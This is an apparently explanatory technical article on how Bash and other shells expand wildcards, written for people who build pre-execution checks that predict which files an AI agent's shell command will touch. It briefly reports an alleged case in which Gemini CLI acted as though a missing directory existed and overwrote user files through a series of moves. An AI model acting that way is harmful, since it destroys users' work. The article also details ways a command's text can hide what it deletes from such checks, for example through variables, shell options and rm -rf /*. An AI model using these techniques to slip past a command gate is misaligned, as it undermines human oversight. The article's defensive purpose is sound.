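# Expanding shell wildcards before a command runs: predicting which files an AI agent's command will touch

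## What does a shell do with a wildcard before a program starts?

A shell is a program that reads commands as text and starts other programs. Bash, which the GNU free-software project maintains, is the usual shell on Linux. People use a shell to copy, search and delete files, and AI agents (language models that carry out tasks on a computer) often do too. The model writes a command, and the software around it passes the command to a shell. Because a wrong command can destroy work, that software may include a pre-execution check. Before a command runs, the check allows it, blocks it or asks a person whether to run it.

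The check has to estimate the command's blast radius, meaning everything the command could change or destroy if it ran. For `rm notes.txt`, most of this is clear from the text, since `rm` deletes files and the file's name is in the command. In `rm *.tmp`, the second word is a wildcard pattern, or glob, which is an unquoted word containing `*`, `?` or `[...]` that the shell tries to replace with matching file names. The matches depend on the contents of a directory, which the command's text doesn't show.

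Take a project directory with seven entries:

```
app.log   app.log.1   build.tmp   notes.txt   .env   .cache.tmp   old/
```

The last is a subdirectory. Files like `.env` often hold passwords and access keys, which is a good reason to check whether a pattern matches them.

### From text to argument list

Suppose an agent proposes `rm *.tmp` in this directory. The shell first breaks the line into two words and parses them as a simple command, that is, a command name followed by its arguments. So far it has not looked at the directory. Next it expands each word, in an order that The Open Group (2024) lays down in POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems:

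1. Tilde expansion, parameter expansion, command substitution and arithmetic expansion, working from the beginning of the word to its end. These put a home directory in place of `~`, a variable's value in place of `$x`, a command's output in place of `$(command)` and a number in place of `$((1+2))`.
2. Field splitting, which cuts the unquoted results of step 1 into separate words, by default at spaces, tabs and newlines.
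3. Pathname expansion, in which the shell reads directories and replaces each pattern with the names that match.
4. Quote removal, which strips the quotation marks and backslashes that the writer of the command used to protect characters.

Bash adds a step called brace expansion before all other expansions, according to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, a page of the Bash manual. This step turns `build.{tmp,log}` into `build.tmp` and `build.log` whether or not either file exists. GNU's *Shell Operation* lists the steps that follow the expansions: Bash performs redirections such as `> out.txt`, then starts the command.

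The first two steps don't change `rm *.tmp`. At step 3 the shell finds an unquoted star in the second word, reads the current directory and compares the names there with the pattern. Only `build.tmp` matches. If several names had matched, the shell would have sorted them by the collating order of the current locale (the system's language and region settings). The command has no quotes to remove.

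The shell then starts `rm` through `execve`, a request to the operating system. *Word Expansion Supports POSIX Shell Interactivity* (Greenberg, 2018) describes `execve` as taking the path of an executable, a list of arguments and an environment. The argument list contains the words that the program receives after all expansion, here `rm` and `build.tmp`. `build.tmp` is an operand, an argument that names what the command acts on, unlike a flag such as `-f`, which changes how the command behaves.

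If a pattern matches any files, the shell replaces it with their names before `rm` starts. When `build.tmp` is the only match, `rm *.tmp` and `rm build.tmp` therefore give `rm` the same input. The program can count its operands but can't detect whether a person typed them or a pattern produced them, so any caution about wildcards has to come from outside `rm`. Putting `echo` in front of the command shows the substitution, as when `echo rm *.tmp` prints `rm build.tmp`. Greenberg reports doing this routinely with scripts that alter files, because a single shell command can easily have wide and irreversible effects. He also counted the commands in three sessions of his own work and found that 9.9% used a program's ability to take several arguments, with `mv`, `cp`, `rm` and `grep` among the most common. This is one programmer's history, and not all of those arguments came from patterns, but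 it suggests that commands on several files at once are ordinary.

The order of the steps has consequences that are easy to miss when reading a command. Consider this line:

```
f=*.tmp; rm $f
```

The shell doesn't perform pathname expansion on the value in an assignment, so `f` holds the literal text `*.tmp`. In the second command, step 1 replaces `$f` with `*.tmp`, and step 3 then treats the result as a pattern. This deletes the same files as before, but a text search of the `rm` command won't find a star.

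Field splitting also comes before pathname expansion, so the shell never splits a name that a pattern has produced. If the directory held a file called `build 2.tmp`, the shell would run `rm *.tmp` by passing that name to `rm` as one argument. The shell does split the value of an unquoted variable. Greenberg imagines a directory containing `file1`, `file2` and a third file named `file1 file2`. If `x` holds the third name, `rm ${x}` deletes the first two files and leaves the third, because field splitting (step 2) has cut the value at the space.

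A pattern can even determine which program runs. The shell expands the first word of a command like any other and takes the first resulting word as the command name, so `./*.sh` runs the first matching script with the names of the other matches as arguments.

In early Unix, a separate program, `/etc/glob`, expanded wildcards. *GLOB(VIII)* (1973), a manual page archived by the Unix Heritage Society (TUHS), describes how it received a command with its unexpanded arguments, expanded them and then ran the command. McIlroy (2017), in *origin of the name 'glob'*, recalled that the early shell had no room for the feature. Dennis Ritchie, co-creator of Unix, rejected that explanation in a message also archived by TUHS, and gave the Fifth Edition sizes as 4,992 bytes for the shell and 1,280 for `/etc/glob`. Stephen Bourne later built expansion into his own shell, which made the separate program obsolete.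 McIlroy always took the name to be short for "global", since a command like `rm *` applied to every file in a directory.

### Quoting and the matching rules

Quoting turns off pathname expansion for the quoted characters. With `rm '*.tmp'`, `rm "*.tmp"` or `rm \*.tmp`, the shell leaves the star unexpanded at step 3 and removes the quoting at step 4, so `rm` looks for a file literally named `*.tmp`. Double quotes still allow variable expansion, so `rm "$f"` in the earlier example would look for the same file. Quoting can also cover only part of a word. For example, `"build"*` is still a pattern because its star is outside the quotes. A check that discards the quotation marks before looking for wildcards can't tell whether a star is a wildcard or a literal character.

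For the characters that remain special, The Open Group defines the following meanings:

- `*` matches any string of characters, including an empty one.
- `?` matches exactly one character.
- `[...]` matches one character out of those between the brackets. A hyphen makes a range, as in `[0-9]`, and an exclamation mark in first place reverses the choice, so that `[!0-9]` matches one character that is not a digit.

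When the shell matches file names, `*`, `?` and bracket expressions cannot match a slash, so the pattern has to contain the slash itself. `*` therefore matches names within one directory only, and matching files inside `old/` requires a pattern such as `old/*` or `*/*.tmp`. The shell identifies slashes before brackets, so it treats the brackets in `a[b/c]d` as ordinary characters, and the pattern matches only a path spelled exactly that way.

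The other rule covers names that begin with a dot, which Unix treats as hidden. A pattern matches such a name only if it includes that dot explicitly, at the start of the pattern or directly after a slash. For example, `rm *` does not remove `.profile`, as the Linux manual page *glob(7)* notes. For the same reason, `*.tmp` did not match `.cache.tmp` above.

Under Bash's default settings, the example directory gives these results:

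| Word in the command | What the program receives |
|---|---|
| `*` | `app.log` `app.log.1` `build.tmp` `notes.txt` `old` |
| `*.tmp` | `build.tmp` |
| `.*.tmp` | `.cache.tmp` |
| `app.log*` | `app.log` `app.log.1` |
| `app.log.?` | `app.log.1` |
| `[!a]*` | `build.tmp` `notes.txt` `old` |
| `*.bak` | `*.bak` |
| `'*.tmp'` | `*.tmp` |

The match list is the set of names a pattern expands to at a given moment, under given option settings (the shell settings that can change the result). If nothing matches `*.bak`, the list is empty and Bash by default leaves the pattern unchanged, according to GNU's *Filename Expansion*. `rm` then reports that there is no file named `*.bak`. The same thing happens when the shell lacks permission to read the directory. Under POSIX this is not an error, and the shell continues as though nothing in the directory matched. A check that runs under a different user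 account from the command could therefore produce a different list.

Shell patterns look like regular expressions, the notation that most programming languages use for searching text, so anyone writing a check can easily confuse the two. In a regular expression, `?` makes the preceding character optional, so `app.log?` would match `app.log`. In a shell pattern, `?` matches exactly one character, so `app.log?` matches nothing in the example directory, since `app.log.1` has two characters after the `g`.

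Some programs match patterns themselves, so the quotes in `find . -name '*.tmp'` keep the shell from expanding the star before `find` can use it. Tribblix's *FNMATCH(7)*, a Unix manual page on pattern matching, explains that the shell removes the quotes before passing the argument to `find`, which then applies the bare pattern to each file in the current directory and its subdirectories. The rules also differ slightly from the shell's, since GNU `find` lets a star match a leading dot. This command therefore finds `.cache.tmp` as well as `build.tmp`, and it also finds any `.tmp` files in `old/`. Appending `-delete` would delete all of them.

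Without the quotes, the shell would expand the pattern first and `find` would search only for files called `build.tmp`. Git, the version-control program, also accepts quoted patterns in commands such as `git rm '*.tmp'` and matches them against the files it tracks. A pre-execution check therefore cannot treat every quoted pattern as harmless and has to identify which program will receive it.

### One text, many blast radii

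The match list alone doesn't determine what a command will do to files. In the example directory, `cat *` and `rm *` have the same match list, but the first prints files and the second deletes them. Flags also change the effect. Plain `rm *` deletes the four visible files but leaves `old` because it is a directory. `rm -r *` receives the same five names and also deletes `old` with everything inside it, including files that aren't in the argument list. Both `rm` commands leave `.env` in place because the leading-dot rule keeps it out of the match list.

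The directory matters even more, because a pattern that does not begin with a slash applies to whatever directory the shell is in at the time. In the example directory, `rm *.tmp` deletes one build file. In a directory where a program keeps unsaved chapters of a manuscript as `chapter1.tmp` and `chapter2.tmp`, the same command deletes those chapters. An absolute pattern such as `/srv/project/*.tmp` applies to the same directory wherever the shell is, but what it matches still depends on what that directory contains.

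The directory's contents can change between runs of the same command. Suppose the agent runs `rm *.tmp`, which deletes `build.tmp`, and then starts a build that leaves forty new `.tmp` files in the directory. If the agent runs the command again an hour later, the shell will pass `rm` forty file names, and one of those files may be the only copy of a test result. A check that compares the command's text with a list of approved commands would allow both deletions.

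## Why can one pattern match different files in the same directory?

Which files `rm *.tmp` deletes depends on both the directory's contents and the shell's settings. Bash has around ten settings that change what a pattern matches or what happens when it matches nothing, so the same pattern can match different files even if the directory hasn't changed. If a check expands the pattern under different settings from the shell's, it can approve one set of files while the command acts on another.

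Most of these settings are on/off options controlled with Bash's built-in `shopt` command. `shopt -s dotglob` turns dotglob on, and `shopt -u dotglob` turns it off. Options are off by default unless the manual notes otherwise, according to GNU's *The Shopt Builtin*. The table below uses the same example directory as before. Each column after "Default" shows the results with one option turned on and everything else at the defaults for Bash 5.2 or later.

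| Pattern | Default | nullglob on | failglob on | dotglob on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `*` | `app.log` `app.log.1` `build.tmp` `notes.txt` `old` | same five names | same five names | the five names plus `.env` and `.cache.tmp` |
| `*.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` `.cache.tmp` |
| `.*` | `.env` `.cache.tmp` | same two names | same two names | same two names |
| `*.bak` | `*.bak`, unchanged | nothing | error, and the command does not run | `*.bak`, unchanged |

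The options nullglob and failglob affect only the last row, so a check that uses the wrong value for either would still give correct answers until a pattern matched nothing. The dotglob option changes the first two rows. When it is on, `*` matches seven names instead of five, so `rm *` deletes `.env`, and any passwords in it, along with the build output.

### When nothing matches

With nullglob on, Bash removes an unmatched pattern from the command instead of passing it on unchanged. With failglob on, it prints an error and doesn't run the command at all. A command with two patterns shows the difference best. In the example directory, `rm *.tmp *.bak` has these outcomes:

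- Under the defaults, `rm` receives `build.tmp` and the literal text `*.bak`. It deletes the file and reports that it can't find the other.
- Under nullglob, `rm` receives only `build.tmp` and deletes it.
- Under failglob, `rm` never starts, so `build.tmp` survives even though its pattern matched.

If `*.bak` were the only operand, nullglob would leave `rm` with no operands. Some other commands, when run without operands, do something quite different from what someone reading the command would expect.

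The same options apply to words that nobody meant as patterns. `pip install requests[socks]` installs a Python package with an optional extra, but the shell treats the brackets as part of a pattern. Usually no file matches. By default the command then works, but under nullglob `pip install` runs without a package name, and under failglob it doesn't run. *Globs*, a page on Greg Wooledge's Bash wiki, gives the similar example of `unset array[1]`, which should remove one element of an array but removes nothing when nullglob is on. The command `> *.foo` opens a file for writing, and by default, if no name matches, Bash creates a file literally named `*.foo`.

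Bash lets a user turn on nullglob and failglob together, although they call for opposite results when a pattern matches nothing. Nikolai Kondrashov turned on both in 2013, found that an unmatched pattern caused an error, and argued on the Bash bug list that it shouldn't. Bash's maintainer, Ramey (2013), replied in *Re: Failglob issues* that the two options are mutually exclusive and that failglob takes precedence. In the source code, when a pattern has no matches, Bash checks failglob first and, if it is on, abandons the command before checking nullglob.

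Whether failglob also stops later commands depends on where the line breaks are. Deutschmann (2018), in *failglob handling*, tried three commands on Bash 4.4: one that turned failglob on, an `echo` with an unmatched pattern, and `echo alive`. Bash printed `alive` when each command was on its own line, but not when all three were on one line, separated by semicolons. Wooledge (2018), in *Re: failglob handling*, then found that a command after `||` didn't run, although it normally runs when the one before it fails. Neither the `then` nor the `else` branch of an `if` statement ran, even when the statement was spread over two lines.

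The reason, as Ramey (2018), in *Re: failglob handling*, explained, is that Bash reads at least one complete line before it runs any part of it. It treats commands joined by semicolons as a single compound command, and failglob makes that whole command fail. He added that the option has worked this way since Bash 3.0. Take these two commands:

```
rm *.bak; rm *.tmp
```

In the example directory, under the default settings, the first `rm` fails and the second deletes `build.tmp`. With failglob on, neither runs. If the agent replaces the semicolon with a line break, the second `rm` runs and deletes the file even with failglob on, unless `set -e` is also on, which makes the shell exit when a command fails. A check that converts line breaks to semicolons before analysing a command would miss this deletion. The tests used a prompt, a script file and lines piped into Bash. They didn't cover several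 lines passed through `bash -c`, the usual way for a program to give Bash a command, so anyone building a check that depends on this difference should test that form too.

### Hidden files and the parent directory

With dotglob on, wildcards match names that begin with a dot, except `.` and `..`, the entries in every Unix directory that stand for the directory itself and its parent. `*` doesn't match either of them under any setting, because GNU requires a pattern to begin with a dot to match them.

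The pattern `.*` begins with a dot, and its star can match an empty string, so before Bash 5.2 it matched `.`, `..`, `.cache.tmp` and `.env` in the example directory. `rm` rejects `.` and `..` as operands, but many commands accept them. An agent might run `chmod -R go-rwx .*` to make the hidden files private. With `..` in the argument list, `chmod` would change permissions throughout the parent directory, including any other projects there.

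Bash 5.2 introduced the option `globskipdots`, which stops patterns from matching `.` and `..`, and turned it on by default. A bug report for the Linux distribution Gentoo compares the old and new behaviour in an empty directory. The pattern `.?` expands to `..` in Bash 5.1.16, but in 5.2.15 it has no match and stays `.?`. Setting the variable `BASH_COMPAT`, which makes a newer Bash imitate an older one in some respects, did not restore the old result. POSIX mode, in which Bash follows the standard more closely, doesn't restore it either. A user asked for `globskipdots` to be off in that mode, but Ramey (2022), in *Re: globskipdots is not disabled by default In POSIX mode*, left it on. A check must therefore account for the version of Bash that will run the command, as well as its options. The old behaviour is still common because the Bash that Apple supplies with macOS has long been version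 3.2.

The variable `GLOBIGNORE` can expose hidden files by accident. It holds a list of patterns separated by colons, and Bash removes any name that matches one of them from the match list. Suppose somebody wants to keep notes safe from careless wildcards and sets this:

```
GLOBIGNORE='*.txt'
```

With `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt'`, `rm *` leaves `notes.txt` alone but deletes `.env` and `.cache.tmp`, because setting `GLOBIGNORE` to a non-empty value also turns on `dotglob`. A setting meant to protect files therefore puts the passwords in `.env` at risk. GNU's remedy is to add `.*` to the list, as in `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt:.*'`.

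The protection for `notes.txt` also fails if the command is `rm ./*`. Debian's copy of *pathexp.c*, the Bash 5.3 source file that handles pathname expansion, compares each ignore pattern with the whole path that the wildcard produced, and a star in an ignore pattern can't match a slash. The wildcard produces `./notes.txt`, which `*.txt` doesn't match, so `rm` deletes the file.

Running `unset GLOBIGNORE` also turns dotglob off, even if a user had turned it on separately with `shopt`. Assigning an empty value, as *Globs* does under the heading "Unset GLOBIGNORE", stops the filtering but leaves dotglob unchanged, so `*` still matches `.env` after `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt'` and then `GLOBIGNORE=`. If the ignore patterns remove every match, Bash applies the rules for nullglob and failglob as though the wildcard had matched nothing.

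### Settings that change what a pattern means

The option nocaseglob, in Bash since version 2.02, makes file name matching ignore case, so `*.TMP` matches `build.tmp`. In Debian's *glob.tests*, part of Bash's own test suite, the pattern `b*` can match a file called `Beware` only when the option is on. A similarly named option, nocasematch, applies to text comparisons inside the shell language and doesn't affect which files a pattern matches.

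A letter range can also match different files in different locales. Some locales order letters as `AaBbCc`, so `[A-Z]*` may match `notes.txt`. According to Bash Hackers' *Pathname expansion (globbing)*, the `globasciiranges` option, in Bash since 4.3, makes ranges follow plain character order, in which all capitals come before all lowercase letters.

With globstar, which arrived in Bash 4.0, the pattern `**` matches files at any depth. With the option off, `**` means the same as `*`. Suppose `old` contains `draft.tmp` and a further subdirectory, `2025`, with `final.tmp` in it. The pattern `**/*.tmp` gives these results:

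| globstar | Match list for `**/*.tmp` |
|---|---|
| off | `old/draft.tmp` |
| on | `build.tmp` `old/2025/final.tmp` `old/draft.tmp` |

With the option off, `rm **/*.tmp` deletes only files exactly one level down and misses those in the current directory. With it on, the command deletes all three files. The two stars match recursively only when they form a whole path component, so `**.tmp` matches the same files as `*.tmp`.

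The `extglob` option adds pattern operators. `@(a|b)` matches either of two patterns, `!(a)` matches anything except `a`, `?(a)` matches zero or one occurrence of `a`, `*(a)` matches zero or more, and `+(a)` matches one or more. In the example directory, if the command is `rm !(*.txt)`, the shell passes `rm` every visible name except `notes.txt`.

Most settings take effect when Bash expands a word, but extglob also changes how Bash parses the line, before any expansion. With the option off, a parenthesis in the middle of a command is a syntax error and Bash runs nothing on that line. As *Globs* points out, a semicolon after `shopt -s extglob` is therefore not enough:

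```
shopt -s extglob; rm !(*.txt)
```

If extglob is off, a line that turns it on with `shopt` and then uses an extended pattern in an `rm` command fails and deletes nothing, because Bash parses the whole line before running `shopt`. The same commands work on two separate lines, but not inside a function body, because Bash parses the whole body before running any of it. Putting the `rm` command in an `eval` string avoids the problem, since Bash parses the string only when `eval` runs. A check that always parses commands with extglob on will accept lines that Bash would reject, and keeping it off will make the check reject lines that do delete files.

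A variable avoids the parsing problem altogether, because its value arrives after Bash has parsed the line:

```
p='@(build.tmp|notes.txt)'; rm $p
```

This line is valid whether extglob is on or off. With extglob off, the value contains no wildcard, so `rm` looks for a file with that exact name. With extglob on, `rm` deletes `build.tmp` and `notes.txt`. In the Bash source, `+(`, `@(` and `!(` mark a word as a pattern only when the option is on. A check that scans words only for `*`, `?` and `[` will miss these patterns.

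The starting value of extglob can vary because whoever compiles Bash sets it. A bug can also change the setting. GNU's *Bash Patch Report* (2022) describes one in version 5.2 that could leave extglob on after nested command substitutions when Bash ran in compatibility mode. Two machines running Bash 5.2 could then treat the same later command differently if only one had patch 12.

### Order, and no expansion at all

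The `GLOBSORT` variable changes the order of a match list but not its members. In the Bash 5.3 source, it accepts `name`, `size`, `blocks`, `mtime`, `atime`, `ctime`, `numeric` and `nosort`, and a leading minus sign reverses the order. `mtime` sorts by when a file's contents last changed, `atime` by when the file was last read, and `ctime` by when its contents or attributes last changed.

The order of the matches makes no difference to `rm`, but `cp` treats the last operand as the destination. `cp app.log*` normally becomes `cp app.log app.log.1`, which overwrites the older log with the newer one. Under `GLOBSORT=-name` it becomes `cp app.log.1 app.log`, and the newer log is lost. Order also matters for `./*.sh`, which runs whichever script comes first. For commands like these, a check has to compare the order of the matches as well as their names.

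`set -f` (noglob) turns pathname expansion off, and `set +f` turns it back on. While expansion is off, `rm *` tries to delete only a file named `*`. A check that ignores this setting errs on the safe side, by predicting that the command will delete every file `*` normally matches. It is more dangerous for a check to treat expansion as off after the shell has turned it back on, because it will then miss files that the command deletes.

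### Other shells

An agent's command may not run in Bash. On Debian and Ubuntu, `/bin/sh` is dash, a small shell that stays close to POSIX. Dash has `set -f` but none of the `shopt` options, and it passes unmatched patterns to the command unchanged. POSIX has no option to remove them. A proposal to the Austin Group, which maintains the standard, suggested `set -N` to do this because many shells had such a feature but each enabled it differently.

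Zsh, the default shell on macOS, treats an unmatched pattern as a fatal error, according to its manual as quoted in the project's mailing-list archive. The error returns an interactive user to the prompt, but stops the whole shell if it happens in a script. Zsh users can get Bash's nullglob behaviour by setting the option `NULL_GLOB`, or for a single pattern by adding `(N)`, as in `*.bak(N)`. Fish, a shell designed mainly for interactive use, also reports an error and doesn't run the command, except with a few of its own commands, including `for`, `set` and `count`, which accept an empty list.

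| Shell, default settings | `rm *.bak` with no match |
|---|---|
| Bash | runs `rm` with the literal word `*.bak` |
| dash | runs `rm` with the literal word `*.bak` |
| zsh | error, `rm` does not start; a script ends there |
| fish | error, `rm` does not start |

Shells also differ in whether they expand wildcards stored in variables. In the earlier example `f=*.tmp; rm $f`, Bash replaces `$f` with its value and then expands the star. Zsh by default does not expand it, so `rm` looks for a file named `*.tmp`.

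A command written for one shell can affect more or fewer files in another. If an agent proposes `shopt -s dotglob; rm *`, Bash turns on the `dotglob` option and deletes hidden files as well as visible ones. Dash has no `shopt` command, so it prints an error, then runs `rm *` and deletes only the visible files. If the command used `&&` instead of the semicolon, dash would not run `rm` after the error.

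### How can a check learn the settings?

Agent software rarely states the shell settings that control how patterns expand. In the experimental agent software that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, the Bash tool's main arguments are a command, a time limit and a working directory. A check given only those three arguments can determine where a pattern will expand, but needs another source for the expansion rules.

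How hard it is to determine the shell's settings depends mostly on whether each command gets a new shell. If the software starts `/bin/sh -c` for every command, changes that earlier commands made with `shopt` or `set` don't carry over. The shell starts from its defaults, and a non-interactive `sh` reads no start-up file. The check then has to account for which program `/bin/sh` is on that machine, its version, and the environment variables it inherits.

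A new `bash -c` is slightly less predictable because environment variables can change its options. If `BASH_ENV` is set, Bash runs the file it names before the command, and that file can contain `shopt -s dotglob` or anything else. Bash keeps the list of its enabled `shopt` options in `BASHOPTS`, and if somebody has exported that variable, every Bash started from that environment turns on the listed options before reading any file. `SHELLOPTS` does the same for `set` options, including noglob. None of these settings appear in the current command's text, but the check can look for all three variables in the environment that the software is about to pass on.

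Interactive shells read `~/.bashrc`, and login shells read `/etc/profile` and a profile file in the user's home directory. Some users set pattern options in these files. In a bug report archived by GNU (2020), a user had turned on failglob in `.bashrc`, and many command-completion scripts stopped working because they didn't quote words that the shell took for patterns. The steps for reproducing the bug begin with `bash --norc`, which skips that file. An agent that starts an interactive shell on a developer's machine inherits whatever pattern options the developer set there.

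A persistent session is the hardest case. Some software keeps one Bash process open and sends it one command after another, so that a `cd`, a new variable or an option setting carries over. If the agent's third command contains `shopt -s dotglob`, its fortieth command still runs with dotglob on. A script run as `bash cleanup.sh` gets its own process, and its settings are lost when that process ends, as Zakaria notes in *use glob options*. A script run as `source cleanup.sh` executes inside the session and can leave its settings behind. *Globs* recommends that such scripts record the old value of extglob and restore it afterwards, but there is no guarantee that they will. Programmers also lose track of these settings in their own code. An open GitHub issue, *decide how we want shopt nullglob, set it only once, enforce it*, describes a build system in which an earlier version had set nullglob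 in the middle of its interactive configuration. The newer code may have lost the setting, and the issue describes the result only as undefined behaviour.

For a persistent session, the reliable method is to ask the session itself, immediately before the command runs:

```
builtin shopt -p
builtin shopt -po noglob
declare -p GLOBIGNORE GLOBSORT
```

`shopt -p` prints every `shopt` option in a form that Bash can read back in, so a check can reproduce the settings elsewhere. With `-o`, it prints the options that belong to `set`. The two variables aren't options, so they need their own line, and `declare` reports an error for either one that doesn't exist. `builtin` makes Bash run its own `shopt` even if a shell function has the same name. Running these commands in a newly started Bash would print the new shell's settings instead.

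A predicted match list is valid only until a shell setting changes, and the proposed command may change one itself. In `shopt -s dotglob; rm *`, Bash expands the star after turning on dotglob, so the settings the check read beforehand are wrong for `rm *`. `set -f`, an assignment to `GLOBIGNORE`, `eval` and `source` can also change how later patterns expand, and `bash -O dotglob -c 'rm *'` starts a new shell with the option already on. `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt'; rm *` filters the match list and turns on dotglob. Without the semicolon, `GLOBIGNORE='*.txt' rm *` does neither for that `rm`, because Bash expands a command's arguments before it carries out an assignment written in front of it.

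## How does the number of matches change what a command does?

A correct match list doesn't always show what a command will do with the names on it. `rm` treats all its operands alike, so each extra match means one more deletion. `mv` and `cp` treat their last operand as the destination. If a wildcard supplies that operand, the directory's contents determine where the other files go, or whether one overwrites another.

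### Two matches

Greenberg (2018), in *The POSIX shell is an interactive DSL for concurrency*, describes a user who means to type `mv * ../other_dir` but presses Enter after the star. The directory contains only two files, `a` and `b`, so the shell expands the command to `mv a b`. Although the user typed no destination, `mv` reports no error. It renames `a` to `b`, destroying the original `b`.

`mv` doesn't normally prompt before replacing a file. According to GNU's *mv*, it does so only if the file is unwritable, standard input is a terminal and the command doesn't include `-f`. The option `-i` makes it prompt every time, `-n` makes it leave existing files alone and `-b` makes it keep a backup, but whoever writes the command has to include these options in advance.

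With two file names, `mv` moves the first to the second. If the last name is a directory, it moves all the others into that directory, as manpagez's *mv* explains. More than two names without a directory at the end cause an error, according to Karlosoft's *Manual of MV(1) (v2.42)*. The same two-word command therefore has these results in different directories:

| Directory contains | `mv *` becomes | Result |
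|---|---|---|
| nothing | `mv '*'` | error, no destination |
| `a` | `mv a` | error, no destination |
| `a` `b` | `mv a b` | `a` replaces `b` |
| `a` `b` `c` | `mv a b c` | error, nothing moves |
| `a` `b` `old/` | `mv a b old` | `a` and `b` move into `old` |

In the example directory from the earlier sections, `mv *` moves `app.log`, `app.log.1`, `build.tmp` and `notes.txt` into `old`, because `old` sorts last. If a build had left a file called `results.txt`, that name would come last and the command would fail. If the build had created a directory called `src`, the four files and `old` would move into `src`.

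Moving files into `old` can also destroy data. If `old` already contains a `notes.txt`, `mv` replaces it by default. The path `old/notes.txt` doesn't appear in the argument list, so a check has to build it from the source name and the destination.

Naming a destination removes only some of this uncertainty. Suppose an agent runs `mv *.tmp archive` and there is no directory called `archive`. If several files match, `mv` reports an error. If only `build.tmp` matches, `mv` renames it to `archive`. An agent that moves files one at a time always gets the rename, so each move after the first overwrites the previous file. The AI Incident Database lists a similar reported case involving Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. The agent allegedly carried on as though a directory existed when it didn't, and its series of moves overwrote all but one file. The reported session used PowerShell,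 Microsoft's shell, but separate `mv` commands would have the same effect.

GNU `mv` lets the writer name the target directory separately, as in `mv -t archive *.tmp`. The command then fails if `archive` doesn't exist, however many files match. GNU's *Target directory* describes `cp`, `install`, `ln` and `mv` as unusual because they accept a variable number of arguments and treat the last one specially. It is hard to check `cp` and `mv` by counting paths, because they often take two paths anyway. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tested a command gate. The only form of command where expansion alone decided the outcome was a `cp` or `mv` whose wildcard gives exactly two sources.

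### No matches

By default, Bash passes an unmatched pattern to the program unchanged, so the result depends on whether the program needs an existing file. When nothing matches, `rm *.bak` fails, but `touch *.bak` creates a file literally named `*.bak`. If an agent later runs `rm *.bak` to clean up, it will delete that file and every real backup made in the meantime. With the pattern quoted, `rm '*.bak'` deletes only the file with that literal name.

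The result of `cp notes.txt *.bak` depends on how many files match `*.bak`. With no match, it creates a copy called `*.bak`. With one matching file, it overwrites that file. With two, it fails because the last operand isn't a directory.

Under nullglob, the program runs without the unmatched operand, and many programs have a default for that case:

| Command, with no match for `*.bak` | Default settings | nullglob on |
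|---|---|---|
| `rm *.bak` | error, no such file | error, no operand |
| `rm -f *.bak` | deletes nothing, no message | deletes nothing, no message |
| `touch *.bak` | creates `*.bak` | error, no operand |
| `ls *.bak` | error, no such file | lists the current directory |
| `cat *.bak` | error, no such file | reads standard input |
| `find *.bak -mtime +30 -delete` | error, no such file | searches the whole current directory |

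The `ls` result, which NIU's *Evaluating filename wildcards* also describes, could make an agent think every listed file is a backup. `cat` waits for typed input, but if the agent's software has connected standard input to an empty source, it finishes at once with no output and reports success, as it would for an empty backup file. O'Reilly's *Expanding to nothing* uses `cat` to explain why Bash keeps the unmatched pattern by default. An error about a missing file is more useful than a program silently waiting for input.

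With `-f`, GNU *rm* ignores nonexistent files and missing operands. When no files match, `rm -f *.bak` therefore prints no message, whether it receives one operand (the default) or none (under nullglob).

The dangerous command is the `find` in the last row, which is meant to delete backups that haven't been modified for over thirty days. Under nullglob, when there are no backups, GNU `find` receives no starting path and uses the current directory instead. It then deletes every file of that age in the directory and its subdirectories, which can include hidden files such as `.env`. A check that treats an empty match list as harmless would allow this command, even though it can delete far more files with no matches than with several.

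### Wildcards after a redirection

A redirection such as `> out.txt` sends a command's output to a file. The file's name isn't part of the argument list, because the shell opens the file itself. Bash does expand a wildcard there, however. In the example directory, consider this command:

```
echo done > *.log
```

Only `app.log` matches, so Bash empties that file and writes `done` into it. `echo` receives only the argument `done` and nothing about the log. With `>>` instead of `>`, Bash would keep the file's existing contents and add `done` to the end. GNU also documents a noclobber setting that makes `>` fail if the target is an existing regular file.

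A redirection can do more damage when its pattern matches one file than when it matches two. If the target were `app.log*`, two names would match. Bash would report an ambiguous redirect and not run `echo`, so both logs would stay unchanged.

Shells differ in how they treat a wildcard in a redirection target. Chazelas (2019), in *redirection to wildcard that match more than one word*, pointed out to the Austin Group that common shells didn't follow its POSIX standard on this. The standard forbids a non-interactive shell to expand the wildcard, and at that time it allowed an interactive shell to do so only if the result was a single word. In response, the group allowed an interactive shell that finds several matches to either fail or use the pattern as a literal name.

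| Shell | `> *.log`, one match | `> app.log*`, two matches |
|---|---|---|
| Bash | writes to the matching file | error, the command does not run |
| non-interactive shell that follows POSIX | writes to a file named `*.log` | writes to a file named `app.log*` |
| zsh | writes to the matching file | writes to both files |

Bash follows the POSIX rule when a program starts it as `sh` to run a script, so the same command can overwrite a log when the agent's software uses `bash -c` but create a file with the wildcard in its name when it uses `sh -c`. With `bash -c`, Bash also expands a wildcard that comes from a variable after `>`, so if `f` holds `*.log`, `echo done > $f` overwrites `app.log`.

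### When a match is a directory

`rm -r` can delete any number of files for one operand, since a directory such as `old` might contain fifty thousand. The shell's wildcard settings don't affect which files `rm` deletes inside that directory, because `rm` reads the directory itself. By default, `rm -r *` leaves `.env` in the current directory but deletes `old/.env`. A check therefore has to search each matched directory as the program would, including its hidden files.

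With the `-I` option, GNU `rm` prompts once before deleting anything if the command names more than three files or the deletion is recursive. `rm -I *.tmp` therefore doesn't prompt when three files match, even if one is the only copy of a test result, but `rm -rI old` prompts for a single name.

A wildcard can also bypass protections that apply to a directory but not to its contents. GNU `rm` normally refuses to operate recursively on `/`, the root directory, which contains every other file and directory. In `rm -rf /*`, the shell replaces the pattern with names such as `/bin`, `/etc` and `/home` before `rm` starts. According to GNU's *Treating 002f specially* (002f is the character code for a slash), the protection applies only to a directory that resolves to `/`. None of these names does, so `rm` deletes everything under them that the user has permission to delete.

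Swinford (2021), in *Bug*, reported similar behaviour for `rm -rf /*/*` to the maintainers of GNU's file utilities. He reproduced it in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine, and noted that `rm` refused `rm -rf //`. Paul Eggert, a maintainer, closed the report because `rm` had worked as specified. Bob Proulx agreed, and compared the accident to riding a bicycle into a lake, which is unfortunate but isn't a defect in the bicycle.

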